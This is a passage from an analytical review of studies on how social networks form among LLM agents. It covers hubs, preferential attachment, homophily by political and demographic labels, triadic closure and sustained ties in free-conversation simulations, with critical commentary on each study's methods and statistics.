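If the agents treat both types alike, the default settings give F(Θ) = 0.2 + 0.6 × Θ. A type with 70 per cent of the communication then has an expected share of 62 per cent at the next step, and its share drifts back towards 50 per cent. If the agents favour one type, that type's share settles above 50 per cent. In either case, the theory predicts that early events do not affect the final division between the types, although luck may still decide which individual agents receive the most communication.

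The proof assumes there is only one such resting point. The researchers give a condition that guarantees this, but their experiments don't meet it, because popularity had a stronger effect on who got a chance to communicate than the condition allows. The assumption is still plausible. After the researchers fitted a model of the agents' decisions to recorded choices, the theory's predictions were off by 10 to 11 per cent on average.

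### When the weaker models became central

The researchers measured an agent's influence by dividing the communication it sent by the communication it received. The amount an agent sent is a reasonable sign of how much attention it got, because other agents had to agree to listen. But the ratio doesn't reflect total volume. An agent that sends 2 units and receives 1 scores higher than one that sends 100 and receives 90, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is a hub.

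When the agent types used different underlying models, agents with the stronger model usually had more influence. GPT-4.1 had more influence than GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the difference varied with the task and the pair of models.

The prompts told the agents which model each agent ran on, so an agent could have favoured GPT-4.1 for its reputation without judging the pitch. The preference is therefore not enough to show that the agents recognised ability. The experiment would need to hide or swap the model labels to show that the pitches caused the preference.

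An agent's role could affect its influence more than its model did. When the researchers gave all agents the same Gemini model but different instructions, explainers gained more influence than verifiers, comprehensive analysts more than selective ones, and agents arguing for a position more than those arguing against it. The researchers then gave the less influential role in each pair a stronger model, but the other role usually stayed ahead. They call this a glass-ceiling effect.

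This shows that prompts matter a great deal, but the agents had assigned roles, so it isn't a case of central members forming without them. Nobody told the explainers to become central, but their instructions may have made their pitches easier to write, since an explainer can offer an answer while a verifier mainly offers to check someone else's.

To see how these networks affected accuracy, the researchers froze them and let the agents communicate for five more rounds on each of 50 questions. Correct answers spread and false ones became rarer when the more reliable agents were central, and the opposite happened when less reliable agents were. False claims reached more of the network when they started with a central agent, and often stayed at the edge when they started there.

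The researchers also reduced how much one role could communicate to the other, for example from explainers to verifiers. Accuracy improved modestly when the influential role was the less reliable one and declined when it was the more reliable one, so concentrating attention helps only if it goes to reliable agents. But every agent in these accuracy tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests don't show what happens when a weaker model is central. The intervention also limited a particular role without removing the advantage of already popular agents.

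### How much the protocol built in

The code chose which agents could make or receive a proposal. It drew existing agents with a probability proportional to their past communication plus a small constant. At the default settings, about 80 per cent of these draws were weighted by past communication, and the other 20 per cent gave every agent an equal chance.

The prompts, however, did not state how many ties each agent had. The agents had no direct way of knowing who was popular, so they could not prefer partners for being popular. Popularity therefore led to further ties mainly through the code.

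The protocol is enough to produce hubs by itself. If the code draws individual agents by the formula given for the types, the amount of communication they receive should follow a power law in its upper range, with an exponent of about 2.7, even if the agents had no preferences and every proposal went through on equal terms. The researchers point out that their networks have more highly connected agents than a network with random ties. That comparison can't show that the agents' decisions created the hubs, since the protocol would produce such a difference even if every agent decided at random.

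The gap between the types is better evidence, because the protocol treats R and B identically. A lasting gap must therefore come from something that differs between them, such as their models, roles or labels. But the protocol can magnify the gap. Suppose the agents slightly favour type R, giving it 60 per cent of the communication when both types propose equally often. R then appears more often, which brings it more communication and still more appearances. By a rough calculation with the default settings, its share settles at about 72 per cent.

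The researchers could separate the two influences by drawing all existing agents with equal probability and measuring how much of the inequality remained. They could also keep the protocol and replace the agents' decisions with random ones.

In some systems the feedback is intentional. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models*, proposed a centrally run network that rearranges its ties according to how the models rate their neighbours, to give truthful models more influence and so reduce false answers. The rules of such a network produce a hub, though the models' ratings help decide which model becomes the hub.

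### Being popular and being seen

On a social platform, a popular agent may gain followers because others see that it is popular, or because the feed shows its posts to more agents. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested these two possibilities separately. They simulated a platform with 500 GPT-4o mini agents, whose personas were based on an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the code picked agents at random to post, repost or follow others. Each agent saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five from other accounts, chosen to favour posts with many reposts.

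In one variant, the researchers replaced the five popular posts with recent ones. In another, they kept the feed unchanged but hid all follower and repost counts. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Version | Gini coefficient of followers | Followers of the top agent | Average followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 0.83 | 203 | 6.9 |
| Recent posts instead of popular ones | 0.51 | 56 | 6.9 |
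| Counts hidden | Little changed | 190 | 8.4 |

Exposure mattered more than visible popularity. Changing the feed cut the top agent's following by almost three quarters, although the average agent had as many followers as before. Hiding the counts made little difference to inequality, and agents followed others somewhat more often.

A strong preference for popular agents in a list experiment may well vanish once the agents have other information. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed GPT-4o mini only tie counts, it based its choices almost entirely on them. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, where it could also read posts and biographies, the counts hardly affected who became a hub, though the two set-ups differ in other ways too.

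Even with recent posts in half the feed, the Gini coefficient for follower counts was 0.51. Assigning the same number of followers at random would give about 0.21, so other causes of inequality remained. One possible cause is the other half of the feed, which still showed posts from accounts the agent followed. Differences in activity are a less likely cause, since the code gave all agents roughly the same number of turns.

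### Telling the explanations apart

A hub can have at least six causes, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Why the agent gains ties | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Others prefer agents with many ties | Display randomly assigned tie counts |
| Early arrival | It has been available for longer | Randomise the order of arrival, or start everyone together |
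| Activity | It contacts more agents, and some respond | Give every agent the same number of turns and messages |
| Name | The model tends to pick certain names | Reshuffle the names before each choice |
| Ability | It gives better answers | Swap the underlying models and keep names, roles and model labels unchanged |
| Exposure | The platform shows it to more agents | Select candidates or posts with equal probability |

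Showing newcomers false tie counts, chosen at random, is a stronger test of whether popularity attracts ties than hiding the true counts. When true counts are visible, an agent may have many ties because it is good, and a newcomer may have picked it without seeing the count. A random count is unrelated to quality, so any extra ties an agent gets when its displayed count is high must come from the count.

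Parallel runs offer another way to separate popularity from ability. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapts a design from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs. One after another, agents choose items from a catalogue and decide whether to recommend them, and later agents see each item's recommendation count. The researchers run several of these "worlds" with the same items, and also have agents choose without seeing any counts.

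If different items win in different worlds, history affected the outcome, as with repeated runs of a society. The independent choices measure how appealing each item is by itself. If the same item wins among the independent choices and in every world, its appeal is probably enough to explain its success. The same design would work with agents in place of items, but the agents' names would need to be reshuffled between worlds. Otherwise, an agent with a name the model tends to pick would win in every world and seem to be better than the others.

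Researchers should also combine these manipulations, as De Marzo and colleagues did, because removing one cause at a time can mislead. If they had only hidden the friend counts, hubs would still have formed, and they might have concluded that popularity had no effect. If they had only reshuffled the names, the hubs would have looked like ordinary preferential attachment, and they would not have discovered that a name could create a hub.

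## Preference for similar agents and for shared contacts

Preferential attachment can explain why a network has hubs but not why it has separate groups, because newcomers that choose contacts only by popularity all end up with the same few. Groups can form through homophily, the tendency to connect with similar agents, or through triadic closure, the tendency of two agents with a shared contact to become connected.

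Suppose 25 agents have chess-playing personas and 25 have gardening personas. If each agent prefers to connect with agents who share its hobby, most ties fall within the two groups, and if the preference is absolute, the network splits in two. Anyone who has read the personas can predict these groups before the agents exchange any messages.

Triadic closure does not depend on the agents' traits. Suppose agent A writes to both B and C and mentions each to the other, and B then contacts C. A newcomer that meets any one of the three can then reach the other two, so small groups that formed by chance gain links and members. Even identical agents could form groups this way, with membership depending on who happened to meet first. Groups formed by closure are therefore better evidence that interaction mattered than groups formed by homophily, which may only reproduce what the designers wrote into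 the personas.

Preference for similar agents and preference for shared contacts are hard to tell apart in a finished network. If agent A prefers chess players and has ties to B and C, then B and C probably both play chess, and a tie between them could come from the shared hobby or from their shared contact with A.

### Measuring the two tendencies

Transitivity measures how often two contacts of the same agent also have a tie to each other:

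transitivity = 3 × triangles / pairs of ties that meet at an agent

The seven-agent network from earlier has two triangles and eleven such pairs of ties, so its transitivity is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding a tie between B and D, which share the contact C, raises it to 9/15, or 0.60, while instead adding a tie between A and G, which share no contact, lowers it to 6/15, or 0.40.

For homophily, the usual measure is the assortativity coefficient:

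R = (share of ties between similar agents − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Suppose A, B, C and D play chess, while E, F and G garden. Seven of the eight ties join agents with the same hobby, a share of 0.875. The share expected by chance is (9/16)² + (7/16)², or 0.508, calculated from the tie ends as for modularity.

R = (0.875 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) ≈ 0.75

R is 1 if no tie crosses between the groups, 0 if ties are unrelated to the trait, and negative if ties mostly join unlike agents. If two groups have equal numbers of tie ends, an R of 0.5 means that a quarter of the ties cross and an R of 0.9 means that 5 per cent do. The numerator is the modularity, Q, when agents are grouped by hobby, so R is Q rescaled to have a maximum of 1.

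A low R doesn't rule out sub-communities, because the researcher may have picked the wrong trait. If A, D and F have dogs and the other four have cats, only two ties join owners of the same animal and R is −0.6, even though the network still has its two triangles. A high R also doesn't prove that agents prefer similar agents. If all the chess players post in one chess forum, they will mostly have ties to one another even if they reply to posts there at random.

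### One kind of information at a time

Papachristou and Yuan (*PNAS Nexus*, December 2025) tested preferences for popularity, shared contacts and similarity in separate experiments.

In a test of popularity, networks grew to 200 agents, and each newcomer saw every existing agent's contacts. All the models preferred well-connected agents. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 chose agents with many ties, while newer models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose the agents with the most ties, which produced star-like networks. Model age may not explain this difference, since Llama 3 came out only two months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

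The power-law exponents fitted to these networks are a poor guide to the size of the hubs. A higher exponent means that well-connected agents are rarer, and Papachristou and Yuan interpret it this way when describing agents in a school. But they interpret the slightly higher exponents of the newer models as a sign of stronger hubs.

The test of shared contacts started from a network of fifty agents in two equal blocks, with many ties inside each block and few between them. Each agent in turn saw which contacts it shared with each agent it had no tie to, then chose one of those agents as a new contact. In a network like this, two unconnected agents share about six contacts on average if they belong to the same block and between two and three if they don't. An agent that prefers those with whom it shares more contacts will therefore usually choose from its own block, which reinforces the groups.

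With every model, transitivity rose and more than half of the new ties fell inside a block. Random choice among the pairs still available would have put only about 35 per cent of new ties there, because many pairs inside the blocks already had ties.

But the blocks existed before any agent made a choice, so Papachristou and Yuan repeated the experiment starting from a random network without blocks. Transitivity again rose more than it did when new ties formed at random. This is good evidence that the models prefer candidates with shared contacts when they can see those contacts, though the agents had little other information to base their choices on.

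When agents could see one another's location, hobby and favourite colour, assortativity was positive for all three traits in every model. Colour mattered about as much as hobby. Papachristou and Yuan compare this with 1971 experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even though the groups were arbitrary.

They also added a lucky number from 0 to 9, which had a much weaker effect, and concluded that the agents gave it less weight. But the number had ten possible values and the other traits had three each, so an agent shared its number with far fewer candidates. Suppose an agent counts how many of the four traits match and picks the five best candidates. By a rough calculation, assortativity would be about 0.6 for colour and only about 0.25 for the lucky number, although the agent gives both the same weight. A lucky number from 1 to 3 would have made a fairer comparison.

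In another variant, the chosen agent had to confirm the tie. It always did, so the right to refuse made no difference.

The claim that these preferences created communities is less well supported. Papachristou and Yuan test modularity against zero, which is too low a standard, and they weight ties by shared traits. They also report positive modularity for the networks that started at random, but Guimerà and colleagues' formula would give such a starting network a modularity of about 0.39 even if it contained no groups.

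The positive assortativity isn't conclusive either, because preferences for several unrelated traits can produce many overlapping groups with no clear boundary between them. The three traits were independent, so agents that shared a favourite colour often differed in location and hobby.

### Filling gaps in real networks

Papachristou and Yuan then gave the models all three kinds of information at once, using five real networks of people. Three recorded Facebook friendships at American colleges, one recorded a year of phone calls in Andorra, and one recorded calls and texts among a company's employees. For each person they sampled, they deleted one contact and asked an agent in that person's place to choose a new one. The agent chose from 15 candidates in the college networks and 5 in the others, and one of the candidates was the deleted contact. It saw each candidate's attributes and existing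 contacts.

The researchers fitted this formula to the choices:

probability of choosing a candidate ∝ ties^*a* × similarity^*b* × shared contacts^*c*

Here *a* plays the same role as the exponent μ in preferential attachment, while *b* and *c* measure homophily and triadic closure, respectively. Similarity is the number of shared attributes, and the researchers rescaled all three quantities before fitting. An earlier version of the study by Papachristou and Yuan gives the weights for each model. The weights for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the company show how much the setting mattered.

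| Model | Caltech: ties | Caltech: similarity | Caltech: shared contacts | Company: ties | Company: similarity | Company: shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 1.06 | −0.94 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.59 | 0.42 | −1.84 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |
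| Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 2.43 | 0.84 | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

When GPT-4 chose contacts in the Caltech network, doubling a candidate's rescaled similarity multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 3.9. Doubling the number of shared contacts multiplied those odds by about 1.5, and doubling the candidate's number of ties multiplied them by about 1.3.

Papachristou and Yuan conclude that homophily is the dominant factor. The results for most models on the college networks support this, but those for GPT-3.5 on the Andorran calls do not, since it gave a weight of 0.53 to the number of ties and 0.21 to similarity. In the company, three of the five models gave more weight to the number of ties than to similarity, even when the weights are compared by absolute value.

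The size of a weight is also a poor measure of importance, because candidates may differ a lot in one respect and little in another. When Papachristou and Yuan modeled GPT-4's choices at Caltech using similarity alone or shared contacts alone, the two models fit almost equally well. When they included both factors, each weight dropped by nearly half. Candidates who shared friends with the agent evidently tended to resemble it too, so the data can't fully separate homophily from closure.

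When friendships were deleted from a Caltech social network, GPT-4 chose the deleted friend about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for random guessing. Its choices raised the network's modularity, dividing it more clearly into groups, but lowered average clustering by about 10 per cent because they completed fewer triangles of mutual friends than the human friendships they replaced.

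Longer lists of 50 or 100 candidates gave similar results. Lists compiled by a recommendation algorithm mostly did too, though they tended to strengthen whichever preference was already dominant. This was usually similarity in the college networks and popularity in the company.

### Employees who prefer managers

The negative weights for similarity in the company mean that agents preferred unlike partners, which network scientists call heterophily. But the only attribute was whether someone was a manager or a subordinate, and the agents' stated reasons were mostly about careers, with subordinates wanting to know managers.

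This looks more like a preference for high-ranking agents than for dissimilar ones. If managers also preferred managers, their choices would count as homophily, and the average would depend on how many subordinates were in the sample. Fitting the formula separately to each rank would show which description is right. In either case, the setting changed what the agents looked for, so they weren't just matching labels.

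Papachristou and Yuan surveyed American adults, asking 100 to imagine being a college student and 103 to imagine being an employee who is not a manager. Each chose one of three profiles, which listed the number of friends and the number of friends in common. The profiles also gave students a similarity score and told employees whether the person was a coworker or a manager. Five models then answered the same questions. Both people and models preferred similar candidates at college and managers at work.

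The models also ranked the three considerations in the same order as people did. This is limited evidence of similarity, because a model ranking three items at random would match one time in six. The people's answers differed from one another far more than a single model's repeated answers did. A society of agents that all run on one model may therefore have more clearly separated groups than a human society with the same average preferences.

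### Which labels divide a network most

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents favoured the most popular candidates when they saw only tie counts. They also ran a version in which each agent had one of two labels, such as liberal or conservative. Each newcomer saw the tie counts and labels of 50 randomly selected members and chose three. Because of the cost, the networks with labels stopped at 350 members instead of 1,500. Over the whole study, they collected more than a million decisions from four models.

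The table gives the assortativity coefficient for each attribute, which the researchers tested one at a time.

| Attribute | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Religious practice | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Ethnicity | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
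| Social class | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Education | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Politics split the networks almost completely, with only about 2 per cent of ties crossing between liberals and conservatives. Religious practice ranked behind age as a source of division and did not differ significantly from age, ethnicity or class. The results therefore don't support Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's conclusions that religion is the other main source of division alongside politics and that beliefs divide agents more than demographic traits do.

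Whether agents grouped by an attribute depended as much on the model as on the attribute. With GPT-4o mini, agents separated by almost any label, while with Llama 4 Scout they showed no assortativity by gender.

An eighth attribute, active or passive interests, gave both positive and negative coefficients. GPT-4o mini (−0.22) and Claude 3 Haiku (−0.32) preferred unlike partners. The researchers reasonably left this attribute out of their averages because its labels were ambiguous, but this excluded the clearest exception to homophily.

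### Ties that cross in one direction

Agents chose across groups more often in one direction than the other. Men chose women more often than women chose men. Likewise, agents without a college degree chose graduates, and agents that did not practise a religion chose those that did, more often than the reverse.

Averaged over the four models, about 45 per cent of all ties went from women to women and about 25 per cent from men to men. If half the newcomers were women, then women chose women about nine times in ten, while men chose men and women equally often. A threefold preference for one's own gender combined with a threefold preference for women would produce this pattern, because the two preferences reinforce each other for women and cancel out for men.

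The assortativity coefficient R can be near zero even when agents strongly prefer one gender. For example, if every agent chose women nine times in ten regardless of its own gender, R would be slightly below zero. Llama 4 Scout's coefficient of 0.01 for gender therefore doesn't show that the model ignored gender.

These preferences also affect which agents become central. In six of the networks, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents labelled as women averaged 7.4 ties and those labelled as men 4.5. Agents that practised a religion averaged 6.6 and the others 5.3. Nobody assigned women a central role, but the gender labels were in place before any agent made a choice, so the gender difference came from how the model reacted to the labels. Visible tie counts may then have widened the gap.

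The researchers did not control for the models' preference for certain names, which they admit may have affected the results. But this preference is unlikely to have caused the divisions, because names were assigned at random and a popular one is as likely to belong to a liberal as to a conservative.

Many triangles can form through popularity alone, without any preference for shared contacts. In the networks without labels, on average nearly half of the pairs among an agent's contacts were connected to each other, although newcomers could not see who was connected to whom. The newcomers had connected to the same few hubs, and the hubs were mostly connected to one another.

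### Comparison with human friendships

Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, compared networks made by models with human ones. They wrote fifty personas that reflected the American population in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and politics, and built networks among them in three ways:

- In the global method, a single prompt asked the model to list all the friendships at once.
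- In the local method, the model played one persona at a time and chose friends from the descriptions of all the others.
- The sequential method was the same, except that the model also saw the friendships formed so far.

Thirty networks made with each method were compared with eight real friendship networks, including those of physicians, students and prisoners. The global method's networks had too few ties and too much community structure to be realistic. The local and sequential methods came close to the real networks in density, clustering, path length and modularity. Only the sequential method produced a few people with far more friends than the rest, which suggests that popularity has to be visible before such hubs form.

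These results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Chang and colleagues put first because it matched the real networks best among six models, but its networks varied less than the real ones.

The study measured homophily by dividing the share of ties that crossed between groups by the share expected from the groups' sizes. For politics, this ratio was 0.18 with the local method and 0.34 with the sequential one, compared with 0.53 in an earlier study of Twitter users. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives roughly the assortativity coefficient, which is about 0.66 for the sequential method and 0.47 for Twitter.

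Offline contacts are less divided still. The isolation index measures how much more conservative the contacts of conservatives are than those of liberals.

| Network | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, local method | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sequential method | 0.53 |
| Twitter | 0.40 |
| People who discuss politics together | 0.39 |
| People who trust one another | 0.30 |
| Family | 0.24 |
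| Neighbourhood | 0.19 |
| Work | 0.17 |

The Twitter figure may be too high for ordinary users, because that study selected people who followed politicians. The other five models exaggerated political division more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no tie crossed party lines and the network split into two disconnected parts.

However, the models seem to have produced less homophily by ethnicity and religion than real networks have. One possible reason is that people mostly make friends at home, at school or in church, which already bring similar people together, while a list gives every persona the same chance to meet every other.

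The eight friendship networks had no data on politics, so Chang and colleagues had to use different groups of people to check structure and homophily. The study therefore does not test whether a model can match both in the same human network.

### Does the list create the preference?

Agents that see each candidate's party may simply choose candidates from their own party, just as agents that see only tie counts may rank candidates by those counts. Their choices would then be weak evidence of whom they would keep talking to.

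Much of the evidence fits this objection. Agents reacted to almost everything researchers listed, including tie counts, favourite colours and, to some extent, lucky numbers. Chang and colleagues found that homophily for every demographic trait rose when that trait was the only one shown. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert always showed a single trait, so their coefficients are probably higher than they would be with fuller descriptions.

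Chang and colleagues tested whether something else could explain the effect of politics. They shuffled the traits among the personas, so that party no longer went together with ethnicity or religion, and separately showed politics alongside just one other trait. Politics still had the strongest effect in both tests. When they asked the model for its reasons, these included politics for 86.7 per cent of its choices, religion for 43.0 per cent and gender for 7.3 per cent, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it actually chose.

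The model then wrote a short list of interests for each persona. Adding these interests to the demographic traits did not weaken political homophily. Showing the model only the interests reduced homophily for every trait, but political homophily remained the strongest.

This last check does not answer the objection. The word "Republican" no longer had to appear, but the interests the model wrote often indicated party, so it was still choosing by what were in effect party labels. "Social justice" appeared for 62.5 per cent of Democrats and 0.2 per cent of Republicans, and "conservative politics" for 41.6 per cent of Republicans and no Democrats.

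The checks rule out the possibility that politics merely stood in for another trait. But every version used a list, so they can't show how strong the preference would be without one. The survey of people has the same limitation, because people who see three short profiles may also choose by the most obvious difference. Their agreement with the models therefore doesn't show that either group would form the same ties in conversation.

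Still, the list can't explain all of these results. Party and gender took up about the same space in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's prompts, yet party had a far stronger effect. Men also chose women, and employees chose managers, which goes against simple matching. These results must come from what the models learned about people or from the setting in the prompt. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which traits a model responds to than of how divided a society of agents will be.

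A fairer test would keep the attributes off the list and let agents discover them by talking. Alisch and colleagues came closer to this by letting agents converse freely, and they did not find strong homophily.

### The models behind these results

The models in these three studies are now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025. None of them was built to reason at length before answering. A model that does so might reject party as a poor basis for choosing a friend, or it might choose by party more consistently.

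The studies show no clear trend for predicting how current models behave. GPT-4o separated the parties more strictly than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama 4 Scout, the newest model studied, had weaker homophily than GPT-4o mini for politics, age, religious practice, ethnicity, class, education and gender. The finding that politics matters most looks more general. Politics was the strongest source of homophily in all six models that Chang and colleagues tested and all four that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested, although its lead was small in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

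## Free conversation: which ties last when agents have memory and no goal

In the list experiments, agents chose among names, tie counts or labels that researchers gave them. In free conversation, an agent learns about another mainly from what the other writes, and it can drop the contact at any time. Most contacts are brief, so we learn more from which ties last than from which ones form.

### Ten identical agents on a grid

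Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, began with agents that had no personas, no memories and no task. They scattered ten agents over a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. All ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and differed only in name and position. In each of 100 steps, each agent wrote a message to every agent within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation that served as its memory, and then moved one square or stayed put.

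The researchers treated agents within message range of one another as a cluster, so a cluster shows which agents were close together, not which ones preferred each other. Agents that had met others chose to stay put more often, which helped hold groups together. But the model also had a strong bias towards moving up and to the right. Agents that drift in the same direction stay the same distance apart, so two that start close together may remain neighbours even if neither seeks the other out.

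Each cluster developed its own vocabulary. Agent 0 wrote the hashtags #agent0, #cooperation and #competition in the first step, agent 1 copied them, and agent 8 picked them up after it joined the two. The grid was empty, but one cluster began to discuss a cave and a hill, and another treasure and trees. Messages within a cluster became similar, while the agents' private memories stayed less alike. This is fairly good evidence that the other agents in a cluster affected what an agent wrote.

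The evidence on personality is weaker. On the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types, nine of the ten agents started with the same type, and the group ended with five types. Three agents ended as ENTJ, the "commander" type, and Takata and colleagues suggest that the agents had grown into leader-like and follower-like roles. However, they also ran the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, and ENTJ was the most common type at every range, including zero, where no agent heard from another. ENTJ therefore can't be a sign of leadership in a group. The finding that contact increased the number of different types is better supported.

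The longest-lived shared hashtags appeared when messages could travel only a short distance, and hardly any new ones appeared when every message reached everyone. Distinct groups in this simulation depended on most agents being out of range of one another, and the researchers set that range.

### The bar and the library

A year later, in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), the same team placed 20 GPT-4o agents around a bar for 1,000 steps. The set-up adapts a classic puzzle in which people enjoy a bar only if it isn't too full. In this version, the bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. Only the agents inside could see in their prompts whether it was comfortable, and no prompt included an instruction to visit.

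Most agents went anyway, and in ten runs they consistently gathered into a crowd before they filled the bar. The researchers counted the agents as gathered once more than 60 per cent were within ten squares of the group's average position. That condition is easier to meet than fitting the same number into a bar ten squares wide, so agents that simply walked to the bar would also tend to meet it first. However, in a control experiment that changed only the word "bar" to "library", the lag between gathering and filling the venue centred on zero and agents mostly walked in alone, which indicates that the grouping depended on what the model associates with bars.

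The code also prevented agents inside the bar from exchanging messages with agents outside, however close they were. Part of the division between the inside and outside groups results from this rule.

Late in one run, the hashtags #collaboration and #positivity spread from one group to the others. Across the ten runs, agents became less likely to leave the bar around the time the first hashtag appeared, but the drop began several steps earlier, so the hashtag can't have started it. Takata and colleagues suggest that the hashtag expressed an agreement that was already forming. They also describe agent 18, which repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others. Nobody had assigned it that role, but this was one agent in a single run.

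### Fifty agents, ten times over

In November 2026, Alisch and colleagues addressed the problem of single runs by running their society of fifty agents ten times, for about 700 hours in all. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. Every run started with the same personas, empty memories, platforms and schedules. After that, the runs differed only through randomness in the model's replies and the resulting changes in timing. The researchers compared the first 56 hours of each run.

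Almost all the agents were in contact with others in the first hours, but most contacts then lapsed. Each hour, the researchers sorted every pair into one of four states: never in contact, in contact for fewer than seven hours in a row, in contact for seven or more, and silent after earlier contact. They call a pair that reaches seven hours a sustained dyad.

| State of the pair | What happens in the next hour | Chance |
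|---|---|---|
| In contact for under seven hours | Falls silent | 56.5% |
| | Stays in this state | about 39% |
| | Becomes sustained | 4.2% |
| Sustained | Stays in contact | 81.4% |
| Silent | Resumes contact | 1.4% |

About one spell of contact in fourteen therefore ended in a sustained pair, since 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.565) is 0.07. With an 18.6 per cent chance of lapsing each hour, a sustained pair would continue for about five more hours on average. Silent pairs had a 1.4 per cent chance of resuming contact each hour, so roughly four in ten would be in contact again within forty hours.

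The longer a pair had been in contact, the more likely it was to continue, with the probability levelling off near 90 per cent after seven hours. The researchers describe this as reinforcement, with each exchange making the next more likely. The same curve would appear if some pairs were more likely to continue from the start and the others dropped out sooner. Suppose 90 pairs each have a fixed 30 per cent chance of continuing every hour, and 10 pairs have a fixed 90 per cent chance. In the first hour, the average is 36 per cent. Six hours later, almost all the weak pairs have gone, and the average among the remaining pairs is 89 per cent.

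By the end, the typical agent had sustained contact with 3.2 others, and 58 per cent of that contact was with one of them. Agents reciprocated 82 per cent of the private-message ties they received.

### Small worlds and communities

The whole contact network had a modularity of 0.43 and a small-world score of 2.8. The score, σ, compares the network with random networks that have the same number of agents and ties:

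σ = (C / C in random networks) / (L / L in random networks)

C is transitivity, and L is the average number of steps between two agents. A score well above 1 means that an agent's contacts are often in contact with each other and that any two agents are only a few steps apart.

Neither figure is strong evidence of sub-communities. The random networks do not preserve each agent's number of ties, so a few very sociable agents could account for part of the clustering. Alisch and colleagues compare modularity with that of human networks but give no score for rewired ones. Guimerà and colleagues' formula also gives 0.43 for fifty agents that link at random and have about four contacts each, and a lower score if they have more contacts.

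The network's density is also unclear. Between 473 and 695 pairs made first contact in each run, an average of 19 to 28 contacts per agent. In random networks that dense, at least 38 per cent of the pairs among an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other. C could therefore be at most 2.6 times its value in a random network, and a σ of 2.8 would be hard to reach. The published scores probably describe a sparser network.

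Of the society's 37 overall measures, 32 were stable from run to run by the researchers' standard, which is lenient and allows a standard deviation of up to 71 per cent of the mean. The median standard deviation was 17 per cent of the mean. The researchers also analysed badge data from 113 people at a conference, taking fifty at a time. The agents matched the people on several measures of contact but differed in their sustained ties.

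### Whether the same pairs come back

On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became sustained in each run. To test whether the same agents would have paired up if the conversations had gone differently, the researchers counted how many pairs recurred across runs. They compared the counts with two null models, one that treats all pairs alike and a stricter one that rewires the sustained ties but keeps each agent's number of partners.

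| Sustained in at least | Observed pairs | All pairs equally likely | Each agent keeps its number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 runs | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 runs | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 runs | 2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Twenty-three pairs formed sustained ties in four or more runs, 1.9 times as many as the stricter null model predicts, and none of the model's 400 rewirings produced that many. For five or more runs, the ratio is 2.7. Certain pairs therefore formed sustained ties more often than the sociability of their two members alone would explain.

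The effect is real in these runs but small, at about eleven pairs more than expected. The 23 recurring pairs account for only one in eight of all the sustained ties, and 370 pairs were sustained in only one run. The result also depends on a fairly strict definition of a sustained pair. It holds at any threshold from five to ten hours but disappears at four.

The reason those pairs recurred is less clear. Alisch and colleagues conclude that stable features of the agents, in combination, predispose them to choose each other. But the agents' schedules were also the same at the start of every run, so two agents that woke at about the same time in the first hour could have met early in all ten runs, whatever their personas. Rewiring does not correct for this. Shuffling the schedules between runs would show whether the same pairs recur.

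This finding concerns lasting pairs, and the study doesn't report whether any agent led the others or stayed central. The table does show indirectly that some agents had many partners in run after run. The expected number of pairs appearing in four or more runs rises from 3.5 to 12.2 when the calculation keeps each agent's number of partners, and it would not rise if different agents were sociable in each run. These agents' conversations went differently each time, which suggests that their popularity came largely from the persona or schedule they started with.

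### What the first two hours predict

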